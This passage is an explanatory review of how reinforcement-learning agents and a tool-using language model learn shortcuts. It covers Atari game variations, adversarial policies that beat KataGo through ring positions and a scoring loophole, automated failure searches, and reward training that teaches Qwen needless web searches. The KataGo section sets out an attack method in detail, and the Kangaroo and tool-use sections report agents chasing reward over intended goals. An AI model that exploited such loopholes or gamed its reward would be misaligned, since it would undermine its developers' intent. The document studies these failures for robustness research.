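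The experimenters tested six algorithms that learn from pixels, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which trains from the experience of many parallel copies of an agent. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and got no further training on the altered ones. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version. The experimenters also tested SCoBots and other agents that receive information about objects instead of ordinary pixels.

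Most of the variations should make a game easier, or at least no harder. To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and assigned each person one of 15 games. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes under test conditions, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The final dataset includes results from 128 people. The table gives scores before and after some of the changes.

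| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
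| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Because the games use different scales, Blüml and colleagues calculate the relative change after subtracting the score of a random player:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

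Here $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the random player's score in the same version. In Pong, $R$ is −20.6 in both versions, so PPO's change is $(5.6 - 38.6)/38.6$, or about −85%, compared with about −10% for IMPALA.

Even IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games in the human study, and the other pixel-based algorithms generally did worse. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at about 20%. People improved in 13 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where added police cars constantly chased the player, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, though their relative loss there was still much smaller than the agents'.

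The agents sometimes did well in the altered games. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031. IMPALA's average across the altered games also stayed above that of expert human players. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its learning algorithm, because in their main description IMPALA is the only pixel-based agent with a more complex network. In the appendix, however, the PPO agents also use an IMPALA-style image encoder. If that is right, the encoder alone can't explain why IMPALA coped so much better than PPO with the lazy opponent.

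The human comparison has weaknesses. Everyone played the original game first, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. Scoring also differed between versions. In Asterix, the change raised a random player's score from 219 to 2,063, so much of the human improvement from 1,358 to 20,384 probably came from objects being worth more points.

Relative changes in score can also make agents look worse than people when both play about equally well. People scored −15 in ordinary Pong, not far above random play, so their scores had little room to fall. Against the lazy opponent they scored −12, only slightly better than PPO's −15 and well below IMPALA's 6. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, IMPALA and people had similar scores. The study shows that people's performance was more stable, not that they were better at the altered games. The broad claim in its title also depends on defining intelligence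 narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks like these.

### An unfamiliar screen or a broken shortcut

A drop in score does not prove that an agent was using a shortcut, because unfamiliar input alone can disrupt a network. In Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when the experimenters turned the agent's boxer red. The agent may no longer have recognized its own boxer. A version of PPO that received masks of the objects' positions instead of coloured pixels scored 96 with either colour, which supports this explanation. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, that would be a capability failure, with no sign of a wrong goal.

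If a change makes a game harder, even an agent that understands the game perfectly may score lower. Blüml and colleagues answer this objection by using simplified games. If people do as well or better after the change, greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the agent's drop in score. This answers the worry about difficulty well, but only partly addresses unfamiliarity. People bring years of experience with moving objects to an Atari game, whereas each of these agents has only ever seen one game, so a change that people hardly notice can be large for the network.

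In this respect, the lazy opponent is a better test than a colour change, because the objects look exactly as they did in training and only the relationship between their positions is new. But any test that breaks a correlation has to show the agent a combination it has rarely or never encountered, so some unfamiliarity is unavoidable. Further controls can separate the effects of unfamiliarity from those of a shortcut.

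One control is to train another agent directly on the altered game. Delfosse and colleagues did this for several variations, using PPO for 10 million frames.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the altered game | Trained and tested on the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, agent can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
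| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, the algorithm can learn the altered version, so the drop reflects what the agent learned from the original. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the altered game scored 0, so a score of 0 there is not evidence of a shortcut. The agents may never have come across a reward in a game without the enemies or barrels.

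The manual for Kangaroo describes the goal as rescuing a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues calculated that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points. An agent that fights monkeys is pursuing the reward it was given, even if the designers intended something else, and removing the monkeys removes its main source of points. When the experimenters removed the dangers and started the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes close to the baby, agents learned to reach the baby. The original failure therefore has more to do with the reward and exploration than with a spurious correlation.

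The direction of an agent's mistakes is more informative than its score. In Pong, a tester could vary the heights of the ball and the opponent independently, record where the agent moves its paddle, and estimate the weights $a$ and $b$ in the formula above. A large $b$ would mean that the agent follows the opponent. An agent merely confused by the new situation would be more likely to move erratically or stay still. The published scores are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

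A tester could also make an equally strange change that leaves the suspected correlation intact, such as adding a third paddle that stands still while the real opponent continues to follow the ball. If the agent copes with the extra paddle but not with the lazy opponent, unfamiliarity becomes a much weaker explanation for its failure. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar principle, with custom versions of Pong that have different rewards. With two balls on the screen, agents concentrated on different balls depending on the version, and because the versions look alike, the reward is the likely reason. That experiment measured attention, however, which does not show how an agent uses a ball's position.

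ReCCoVER includes a control because it compares the agent with policies that ignore some features. The same idea would work in Pong by training an agent with the opponent hidden from the start, then testing it against the lazy opponent. Success would show that watching the ball is enough. But it would not show whether the original agent uses the opponent as a guide or fails only because the opponent is in an unusual place. The taxi test is ambiguous in the same way, because after the destination changes, the full policy receives an unusual combination of destination and passenger description, while the policy that ignores the description receives an ordinary input. The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which feature to remove.

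For Pong, the evidence of a shortcut is strong. The decision tree of the SCoBots agent explicitly used the opponent's paddle, and agents that learn from pixels failed when the opponent stopped following the ball. They also failed when the opponent was invisible but kept playing, which left the ball's movement unchanged. For most of the other variations, the only evidence is a lower score. DQN's score in Freeway fell from 27 to 0 when all the cars stopped. Perhaps it had learned to wait for a moving gap, or perhaps the motionless traffic disrupted its network in some other way. The results establish that these agents are brittle, but Blüml and colleagues go further and consistently attribute the drops to shortcuts.

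### Cost and prior guesses

Running ReCCoVER's tests takes little computation. In the taxi task, running five policies for three steps each in about 141 alternative environments takes roughly 2,100 steps. Training the subset policies takes most of the computation, because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. The tester also needs the agent's value function and a simulator that can set each feature separately.

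HackAtari works with agents that someone else has trained and needs no access to their networks. Its changes to memory barely increase the running time. The 2025 study used about 1,500 episodes for each agent, or around 18,000 in total, though training its own PPO agents took another 500 to 700 hours of GPU time. A person also has to find the right memory cells for each game, write the change and check that it makes the game easier. For that check, the study paid each participant £7 plus a bonus of up to £3.

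The tester also has to guess different things with each method. With ReCCoVER, the tester has to list features that include both the misleading cue and the one the agent should use, but doesn't have to know which of them the agent has confused. The program then tries many values and reports which feature to ignore in which state. This advantage is weaker in the published tests because their short lists of feature subsets already contained the answer.

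A tester using HackAtari has to think of each change. The idea for the lazy opponent came from a specific suspicion, formed by reading an agent's decision tree. Other changes need hardly any theory about what the agent is using. For example, moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. But the result is vaguer, because the drop in score does not show which cue the agent relied on. A program that automatically searched for situations in which an agent fails could spare the tester from inventing changes, but someone would still have to explain the failures.

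Publishing a set of variations can also make it less useful. Blüml and colleagues warn that developers may build agents to cope with the particular changes in HackAtari. An agent trained against the lazy opponent could pass that test and still rely on another cue that nobody has thought to alter.

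## Searching automatically for situations in which an agent fails

A program that searches for failures only needs a way to recognize them, so it can find situations that a tester using HackAtari would never think of. The best-known example comes from the board game Go, where researchers trained a weak program to beat a far stronger one by steering the stronger program into positions it misjudges.

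### An opponent trained against one program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

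KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the research, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo runs a tree search, which tries sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much it searches.

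Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Two changes to ordinary self-play made the adversary look for weaknesses. It learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

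The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo, so it first trained against an early version. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. This worked in 99.9% of games, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues closed the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, then repeated the adversary's training.

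The second adversary instead won by getting KataGo to build a large group that closed into a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in these games, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. In the games below, the adversary searched with 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
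|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Loophole closed | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Loophole closed | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

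The adversary itself plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Its strategy doesn't depend on a memorized sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

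### Why the ring causes a mistake

In Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that ring-shaped groups are very rare in the training data, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups. For example, a rule of thumb is that an eye usually doesn't protect its group if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But on a ring, two eyes that look worthless by this rule can keep the whole group alive. Rings sometimes fool people too, but people usually understand the idea quickly once someone explains it.

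As in the Frozen T-Maze, something outside the agent has to push it into the states that expose its mistake.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared each layer's outputs (activations) on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. A later version of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions, differed from the original in much the same channels. This links the channels to the error, but does not show what they compute or whether changing them would correct the network's judgement.

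Another possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, whose layers mainly combine information from neighbouring points. KataGo's creator had suggested that such layers lead the network to learn a local rule for whether a group is alive. For instance, the rule might follow a group from stone to stone and add up the liberties. This could work on a branching group, but on a ring it might return to its starting point and count the same liberties again.

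In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether convolution causes the vulnerability by training a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can directly relate distant parts of the board. With enough search, the program played at the level of top human players. An adversary fine-tuned against it still won 78% of games by using rings, so convolution cannot be the sole cause. The researchers suspect self-play is a cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions. They did not train a comparable program without self-play to test this.

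Calling this failure a shortcut is therefore an interpretation. Wang and colleagues describe a blind spot, and Tseng and colleagues describe a feature that the network fails to represent. The creator's account fits the definition of a shortcut, since a rule that works on ordinary groups would fail on rings, but neither study identified such a rule in the network. With so few examples, the network may instead have learned nothing reliable about rings. In either case, KataGo still plays to win, so this is not goal misgeneralization.

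### What happened when KataGo trained on its failures

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

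Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. The table shows how well new adversaries did against each defended program.

| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's visits | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network, attacked without rings | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
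| Nine rounds against changing adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds, with a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rate of the first adversary in the table fell as KataGo searched more, reaching 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, published by the research institute FAR.AI.

The attack without rings was new. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, then could not take one back because of the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. The exchange also brought one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves it forbids.

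For the defence with nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary, and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits. The final adversary still learned to exploit KataGo, using 26% as much computation as KataGo's training. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much, but its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

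The adversaries' rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the rings in much the same way, but the network's defence against one kind of ring often failed against another. The network seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general principle.

A larger share of revealing games might not solve this. The distinguishing levels used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues broke a simple link, such as the one between the cheese and the corner, whereas rings can appear in a vast number of fights. Searching for new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as the defence, which limited how many kinds of ring KataGo could train on.

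*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network with both convolutional and transformer layers that evaluates rings significantly more accurately than a purely convolutional one. In the undated Go Magic interview, KataGo's creator says that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the formerly problematic positions correctly. He attributes this to the added examples but considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination can still cause a mistake.

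### Predicting failures from a training log

Training the ring adversary took more than 2,200 GPU days, and the method requires an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which uses less compute and doesn't train an adversary. It searches for settings where agents in a multi-agent game do badly. For a robot or a self-driving car, a tester can search over starting configurations, such as the layout of a car park or the shape of a road.

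Each test can take tens of seconds in a simulator, so trying every candidate is too slow. A surrogate model reduces the cost by quickly predicting which tests are likely to fail. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, build on an earlier tool called INDAGO, which works as follows:

1. INDAGO reads the agent's training log, which records the configuration of each episode and whether the agent failed.
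2. It trains a small neural network to estimate the probability of failure, $f(c)$, from the configuration $c$.
3. A search algorithm looks for a configuration with a high estimate.
4. The simulator runs the finished agent in that configuration to check whether it really fails.

The search can use a hill climber, which repeatedly changes one configuration and keeps the changes that raise the estimate. It can instead use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of configurations and makes new ones by combining and altering the most promising. Both methods start from failures in the log.

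INDAGO's surrogate learns only from configurations and outcomes. DreamTest also uses the observations, actions and rewards from every step to train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold. Because the world model also predicts the agent's actions, DreamTest can generate whole episodes without running the simulator or the agent.

At each step $t$ of an imagined episode, the model outputs a probability $\hat d_t$ that the episode ends there and a prediction $\hat y_t$ that it ends in failure. The score for the episode is

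$$s = \sum_t \Bigl[\hat d_t \prod_{j<t}(1-\hat d_j)\Bigr]\hat y_t.$$

The part in square brackets is the probability that the episode lasts until step $t$ and then ends. In an invented example, an episode has a 10% chance of ending at the first step, 45% at the second and 45% at the third. If the failure predictions at those steps are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the score is $0.09 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.36$. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes, and the search algorithm looks for configurations with a high average.

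Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on three tasks. In Parking, a car has to reach a slot without hitting other cars, and 24 numbers describe the goal, the car's starting position and the occupied slots. In Humanoid, a simulated body has to stay upright for 300 steps from slightly altered starting poses. In DonkeyCar, a self-driving task, the tester varies the road. The table compares DreamTest with the strongest existing method on each task.

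| Task | Improvement in predicting failures | Largest improvement on configurations outside the training range | Additional new failures found with the same number of simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 97% | 145% | 29% |
| Humanoid | 12% | 29% | 22% |
| DonkeyCar | 39% | 44% | 79% |

The first two columns use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a method ranks most failures above most successes. A random ranking scores about the same as the failure rate, which is only 1–3% in Parking, so a 97% improvement doesn't mean the predictions are accurate. The last column is more useful to a tester because it counts failures the simulator confirmed.

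### Old failures and repeated failures

Xu and colleagues also corrected two problems in how earlier studies measured success. The first is that a training log records results from an agent that was still learning, so a configuration in which it failed early in training may be easy for the final agent. They therefore reran held-out configurations with the final agent and used the new results.

In Parking, new results for 4,547 configurations differed from the logged results in only 91 cases (2%). Of these, 71 changed from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. By these figures, roughly 60% of the recorded failures were out of date, so a surrogate that reproduced the log perfectly would have been wrong about most of the failures it predicted.

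The second problem is that a search starting from known failures can return those same failures. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only new failures. A search could still inflate this count by making tiny changes to a known failure, so they also grouped failures by the agent's behaviour. Whether they used 2 groups or 40, DreamTest's failures covered the most groups in nearly every comparison.

These corrections improve the evaluation, but DreamTest still learns from the log, so its imagined agent may partly resemble earlier versions of the real one. If DreamTest wrongly predicts a failure, this wastes only one simulator run, since the final check will reject it. Wrongly predicting success is more serious because the search may never test that configuration.

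### Situations that the environment can produce

World models can also fail in unusual situations. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches for conditions in which a world model's forecasts are badly wrong. Its requirements for a good test apply equally to testing an agent's choices.

The test must use a "valid natural input", which is one that the environment can produce through its ordinary reset function or through actions, and that passes checks the tester fixed in advance. For example, a car park with two cars in the same slot would be invalid, so a crash there would not be evidence of a fault in the driving agent. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of a study that made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board, because the record of moves then implied that KataGo had chosen a poor move it never made.

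Other participants in the environment must also behave validly. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use an optimizer to find encounters at sea in which their agent breaks the traffic rules, and then train the agent on those encounters. They require the other vessel to obey the rules that apply to it, because otherwise it could force the agent to break the rules.

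A valid situation need not be common, which is an advantage for exposing shortcuts because the situations that reveal them are often rare. However, Shi and colleagues stress that their search does not estimate how often failures would occur in use. A tester who finds 50 failures by searching for them therefore cannot conclude that the agent fails often.

Searching also tends to exaggerate the failures it finds. If outcomes are partly random, the worst of several thousand results is probably due partly to bad luck. Shi and colleagues therefore repeat the selected tests with new random seeds after the search. They also test inputs that differ by one small step in one variable, to see whether the failure extends beyond a single point.

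They demonstrated this on PushT, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block. Given 64 tries among 12,016 candidates, their search method, BasinLens, found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search and 40.6% for a standard method that balances promising and uncertain candidates. The difference from the standard method could be due to chance ($p = 0.061$). In a separate test, the average risk score was 1.252 around the worst inputs and at most 0.608 around the control inputs. The failures therefore covered small regions rather than isolated inputs.

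### From a failure to a spurious correlation

Even a valid and repeatable failure does not show what caused it. If a search finds a layout where the parking agent hits another car, the agent may have learned to follow a misleading cue, the space may be too tight for any driver, or the agent may never have learned to turn sharply enough.

To show that a spurious correlation caused a failure, a tester has to identify the cue and check that it was correlated with the correct action during training. The tester then has to compare matched situations in which the cue differs but the correct action and the difficulty stay the same.

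In an invented parking example, the goal slot in training usually had a gap (an empty slot) on its left, and the tester suspects that the agent heads for the gap instead of the goal. The tester builds pairs of layouts with the same goal and starting position but the gap in different places, and checks that another driver can park in both. An agent that follows the goal should drive to the same slot each time, while one that follows the gap should change direction when the gap moves. The tester can then keep the gap fixed and move the goal. If the agent still heads for the gap, general confusion is unlikely to explain its behavior.

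These pairs need to include new layouts as well as those that the search found. The agent's failure in a layout that the search found may depend on an exact combination of details, so almost any change could make the agent succeed. Moving an irrelevant parked car by the same distance is a useful control. If this reduces failures as much as moving the gap does, the gap has no special role.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) applies matched comparisons to a language model that plays Go. A move is atari if it leaves an opposing group with exactly one liberty. The test uses 1,000 pairs of positions that differ by a local change. In each pair, move A is atari only in the first position, and move B is atari in neither.

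The model classified move A correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. If the test had used only the first positions, the model would have scored 72.7% on move A and appeared fairly competent. These results suggest that it often reacts to features that accompany atari, such as a group having few liberties, rather than to whether exactly one liberty remains. It classified move B correctly in both positions in 91.8% of pairs, so the local changes did not disrupt its answers in general.

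A similar test of KataGo could use many pairs of positions that differ in whether a ring is closed but not in the group's fate, and other pairs that differ in the group's fate but not in the ring. If KataGo's judgement changed with the ring rather than the fate, that would be much stronger evidence of a shortcut than its losses are. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison between two positions one stone apart, but they used it to study activations.

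### When failure counts point to the wrong stage

Training an agent most where it fails most often can be a mistake, even when all the failures are real. Chen and Xie (2026) explain why in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*.

Slay the Spire 2 is a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting through three acts. A winning run at the highest difficulty takes several hundred decisions, and many runs end in late fights that the agent seldom reaches. In one early measurement at the lowest difficulty, the boss of the third act accounted for 7% of an agent's decisions and 59% of its losses. Chen and Xie therefore save situations from earlier runs and start about half of the training episodes from them. They divide these situations into 12 types and choose each type roughly in proportion to recent losses in that type.

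To show the weakness of this rule, they imagine a run with two independent stages. The agent passes the first with probability $p_1 = 0.6$ and the second with probability $p_2 = 0.5$, so it wins $p_1p_2 = 30\%$ of runs.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate among runs that reach the stage | 60% | 50% |
| Share of all runs lost there | 40% | 30% |
| Share of runs won if this success rate rises by 10 percentage points | $0.7 \times 0.5 = 35\%$ | $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ |

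A small improvement helps more at the second stage than at the first, even though counting losses would favour the first. The first stage causes more losses partly because every run passes through it, whereas 40% of runs never reach the second. In general, a small improvement $\Delta$ at the first stage raises the overall win rate by $p_2\Delta$, and the same improvement at the second raises it by $p_1\Delta$.

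In this example, the failure rate among runs that reach each stage is a better guide to where to practise, since it is 40% at the first stage and 50% at the second. It is still incomplete, because the same amount of practice may improve one stage more than the other. Practising the first stage would be better if its success rate rose more than 1.2 times as much as the second's for the same effort.

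Real stages are also rarely independent. A poor deck from the first act can make the final fights unwinnable, so the mistake may come long before the loss. Chen and Xie partly account for this by assigning 65% of each combat loss to the type of fight in which it occurred and 35% to the start of the act, which represents the deck-building choices made since then.

They also tested the rule in 18 training runs from six random starting networks, comparing it with restarts spread evenly across the 12 types of situation. For one character, the Regent, restarts based on losses did better from all three starting networks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. For another, the Silent, the effect was small and sometimes negative.

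## Language models that learn the wrong reason to call a tool

A search for failures can miss a shortcut that doesn't harm the agent's performance. For example, a language model with access to web search might look up a maths problem unnecessarily, ignore the results and still give the right answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model that made such searches when the prompt contained an irrelevant label.

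### How reward teaches a model to call tools

The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. When it writes a search query or Python code between special markers, the surrounding program runs the search or code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, checks the final answer, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

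The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times (eight here). It compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the choices in the better answers, including tool calls, more likely. If the answers that used search were usually right, the model learns to search more. But all eight answers respond to the same prompt, so comparing them cannot show whether the model should search because of the question or because of a label attached to it.

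The reward also gives little reason to drop a harmless search. For a prompt $x$ and a choice of tool $T$, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(R=1 \mid x) = \sum_T \pi(T \mid x)\, P(R=1 \mid x, T).$$

If the agent solves a maths problem 57% of the time whether or not it searches first, its overall success rate is 57% at any search rate, so training doesn't correct how often it searches.

### A label on every factual question

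The training set contained 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, where web search helps, and 500 problems from DeepMath, which typically call for Python. In each run, the experimenters added one cue to every question from one of these sources.

Six cues suggested a tool but did not indicate whether a question needed one. Three suggested search: a label resembling a web-index entry, the label "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between tags, which is common in systems that answer from retrieved documents. The other three suggested code: a notebook-cell header, a line naming the Python interpreter, and the label "code".

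The experimenters tested the agent by giving it the same question with and without the cue and comparing how often it called the tool. This test changes only the prompt. It doesn't steer the agent through a series of states, and the agent doesn't explore. The experimenters had to know which cue to change, as Suau and colleagues did when they swapped the signal in a network's input.

The table shows how often agents searched when solving maths problems, after training with search cues on factual questions. GSM8K is a set of maths problems that did not appear in training.

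| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath, with and without the cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with and without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| "Reference" label | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

An agent trained on the same questions without cues searched at most 1.8 percentage points more often when a cue appeared in the test. The large increases therefore came from training with the cue.

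On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so the problem was barely visible in accuracy. The answer tags lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%. That drop is larger than the share of problems on which the agent searched, so the tags probably also interfered with its answers in some other way.

### When the label is less reliable

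Yang and colleagues then varied what share of the training prompts with the answer tags called for search. At 80%, for instance, one in five prompts with the tags was a maths problem.

| Share of tagged prompts that called for search | Extra searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
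| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappeared somewhere between 80% and 70%. At 50% the tags carried no information about the tool, so the remaining 2.1 points are probably noise. The experimenters tested only one cue this way, with one training run per setting, and leave open whether other cues have the same threshold.

Counterexamples had to be more common here than in the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where it was enough for distinguishing levels to make up 1% to 10% of training. One likely reason is that a mouse loses reward when it follows the shortcut in such a level, whereas a needless search may not reduce the language model's reward. Training was also short, with 30 updates covering the 1,000 questions about twice.

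### Competence, meaning and vulnerability

The code cues had little effect. On factual questions from Natural Questions, the notebook header lowered the rate of Python calls by 0.3 points, and the "code" label raised it by 0.7. The line naming the Python interpreter raised the rate by 5.2 points, but the same line raised it by 4.1 points in an agent trained without cues.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between search and code to the agent learning to use search well but not Python, which left no reliable habit for the code cues to trigger. During training, validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths.

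Alternatively, the code cues might have been poor. To check this, the experimenters swapped the two types of cue, attaching code cues to factual questions and search cues to maths problems. The table gives the range of changes in tool calls across all cues and test sets.

| Tool that the training questions called for | Cue's meaning matches the tool | Cue's meaning does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Search, which the agent learned to use well | +7.7 to +39.2 points | 0.0 to +3.5 points |
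| Python, where it made little progress | −0.3 to +5.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |

A large effect appeared only when the agent had learned to use the tool and the cue's meaning matched that tool. The evidence that meaning matters is less clear than it looks in the table. A code label on a maths problem gives the agent two reasons to use Python, which could hide a learned link between the label and search. A meaningless label would have been a cleaner test. The researchers acknowledge that the answer tags are not obviously about search, yet on DeepMath the tags had a larger effect than the word "reference".

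Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more vulnerable to such shortcuts as they become more capable. However, their experiments compare two tools in one model rather than models of different ability. They also do not separate the effect of competence from that of recent improvement. After training without cues, the agent scored about 56% on maths questions (DeepMath) and 55% on factual questions (Natural Questions), but training had greatly improved only its factual answers.

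A narrower explanation is that a model links a cue to a tool while training is making it use that tool more often. A model that already used Python well might then avoid learning this link, because training would have little to change. A stronger model might also be better at recognizing when it needs a tool. Giving the same cue to models that start with different levels of skill would help test these explanations.

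### A penalty for needless calls

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls}).$$

A correct answer scores 0.5 with one unnecessary search and 0 with two. GPT-5 Nano classifies each call as necessary or unnecessary based on the question, the tool, and the query or code. Under its instructions, a call is necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, so using a tool for convenience, such as for easy arithmetic, is unnecessary.

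With this penalty, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of maths problems, with or without a cue. Accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index label rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Nobody had to tell the judge which cue was misleading, but the designers had to know that the shortcut affected the choice of tool.

The published results for the penalty cover only maths problems, where an agent that never searched would do just as well. Yang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves performance, but to support that conclusion they also need results on factual questions, where the agent should still search.

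The method also depends on the judge being accurate. The researchers warn that it may be biased, and they do not report checking its decisions. The "competent model" standard may not suit a small agent, which could need Python for a calculation that a larger model can easily do without it. A more direct measure would be to have the agent attempt the question several times with the tool and several times without it, but this would require many more runs.

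The synthetic data make the shortcut unusually easy to isolate. In the main experiments, one label appears on every question from one source, and the source largely determines which tool is useful. Real prompts contain many overlapping cues, and some tasks require both tools. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

### Choosing experiments in the Blicket Test

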